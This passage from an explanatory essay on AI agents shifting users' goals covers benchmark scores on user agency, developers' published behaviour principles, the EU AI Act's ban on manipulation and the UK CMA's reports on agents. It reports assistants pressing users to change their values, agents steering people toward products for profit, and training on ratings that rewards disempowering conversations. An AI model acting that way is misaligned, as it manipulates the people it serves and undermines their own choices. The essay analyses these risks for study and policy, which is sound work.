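| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to her | 38.7% |
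| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Helping her work it out | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining its limits | 37.2% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 23.3% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. An assistant can evidently leave a decision to its user while still pressing her to change her values. When users asked for an important decision, the typical assistant expressed hesitation but still recommended an option.

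People disagree about what supports agency, and an experienced user may prefer an assistant that makes a sensible guess to one that asks. Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, individual raters agreed with the average of the others at 0.32, and the o3 model agreed with the average human rating at 0.58. The model is therefore usable as a judge, but the average it was compared with comes from people who often disagreed with each other.

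The scores describe models available by mid-2025, which developers have since replaced. Some of the behaviour was also fragile. The best model at asking questions, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse after almost any addition to the message, including a word limit. Yang's work covers different behaviour in newer models and found that they still differ widely. It also complicates the scoring, since pushing back can protect one user from a hasty decision but override a decision another user has already settled.

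The benchmark's largest gap for studying agency transfer is that each test is a single exchange. Most of the simulated users know what they value or want, and the assistant has no chance to influence them over months. Nadia's agent could score full marks on all six dimensions and still propose the race a year later. Sturgeon and colleagues expect many effects on agency to be too subtle and slow for a test like theirs to detect. A longer version could simulate a year of requests from a user with no settled priorities, then compare the goals she reached with different agents.

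### What developers have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026 version) accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who wants working code may not want to learn to write it. This standard is close to Frankfurt's test for desires and has the same weakness, since relying on an agent can change what a person endorses.

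OpenAI's 2026 explanation of its Model Spec, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, describes the document as defining how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and "respect user freedom". The company's announcement of an earlier version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, was more specific, stating that models should "empower users to make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda", while working to understand users' goals and clarify uncertain details.

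A rule against agendas covers an agent that favours a sponsor's products, but it may not cover an unintended bias, such as a tendency to suggest goals with dates and numbers. Written principles also need to be checked against how models behave. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% on leaving important decisions to users, and its o3 model scored 48.8%.

Whether AI systems follow these principles will depend partly on how they are trained. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with Claude that risked disempowering them, so a developer that trained only on ratings could undermine its own rules. Penalizing systems for shifting users' preferences, which Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated users, would help counter this, but someone would have to decide which shifts are acceptable.

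### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, and materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability, or social or economic situation.

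The ban covers distortion that is either the system's objective or its effect, so the developer doesn't have to intend it. Unintended drift would still probably fall outside the ban in most cases. Nadia could read every suggestion her agent made, so the technique was not subliminal, even though she didn't notice the suggestions' combined effect. The suggestions were not deceptive or purposefully manipulative either, and taking up running is hard to describe as significant harm.

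An agent would come much closer to violating the ban if it invented reasons to keep a user paying for a goal she wanted to drop, and she lost a lot of money as a result. The ban therefore best suits deliberate steering and severe outcomes. Any rule that requires proof of harm is hard to apply to a slow change that leaves a person content.

### The UK regulator's report on agents

*Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), comes closer to describing agency transfer. It warns that people may "defer too readily to automated decisions" and become less able to scrutinise them. It adds that sustained delegation may weaken people's ability to notice when an agent departs from their preferences, unless designers build in clear boundaries, prompts and ways to override the agent. The paper is still concerned with agents that fail to serve people's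 preferences, not with agents that change them.

The report also warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that earn more for a business but suit them less. Personalisation could make such steering harder to notice. The CMA says an agent is likely to break existing law if it steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal, and the law firm Ashurst's *Free agent?* notes that fines can reach 10% of global turnover.

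Economic interests are a narrower category than goals. Nadia might have a case under consumer law if her agent proposed races because it took commission on the entries. If it proposed the same race because runs were easy to schedule, the law would offer her little, since her only financial loss would be an entry fee she was happy to pay.

The UK's CMA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, along with the regulators for finance, data protection and communications. According to the CMA, the forum's members published a joint statement on 30 October 2026 about how existing rules apply to personal agents. The forum's earlier paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, argues that regulation should enable innovation while protecting consumers.

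In its work on competition, the CMA raises the concern that users may find it hard to switch agents if they can't move their data, preferences or the agent's "memory" of them, so its report supports making these portable. Portability also affects users' ability to take back their goals. If Nadia exported a profile built from suggestions she had accepted, the old agent's influence on her would carry over to the new one. A portable record would serve her better if it kept the goals she had stated separate from those the agent had inferred.
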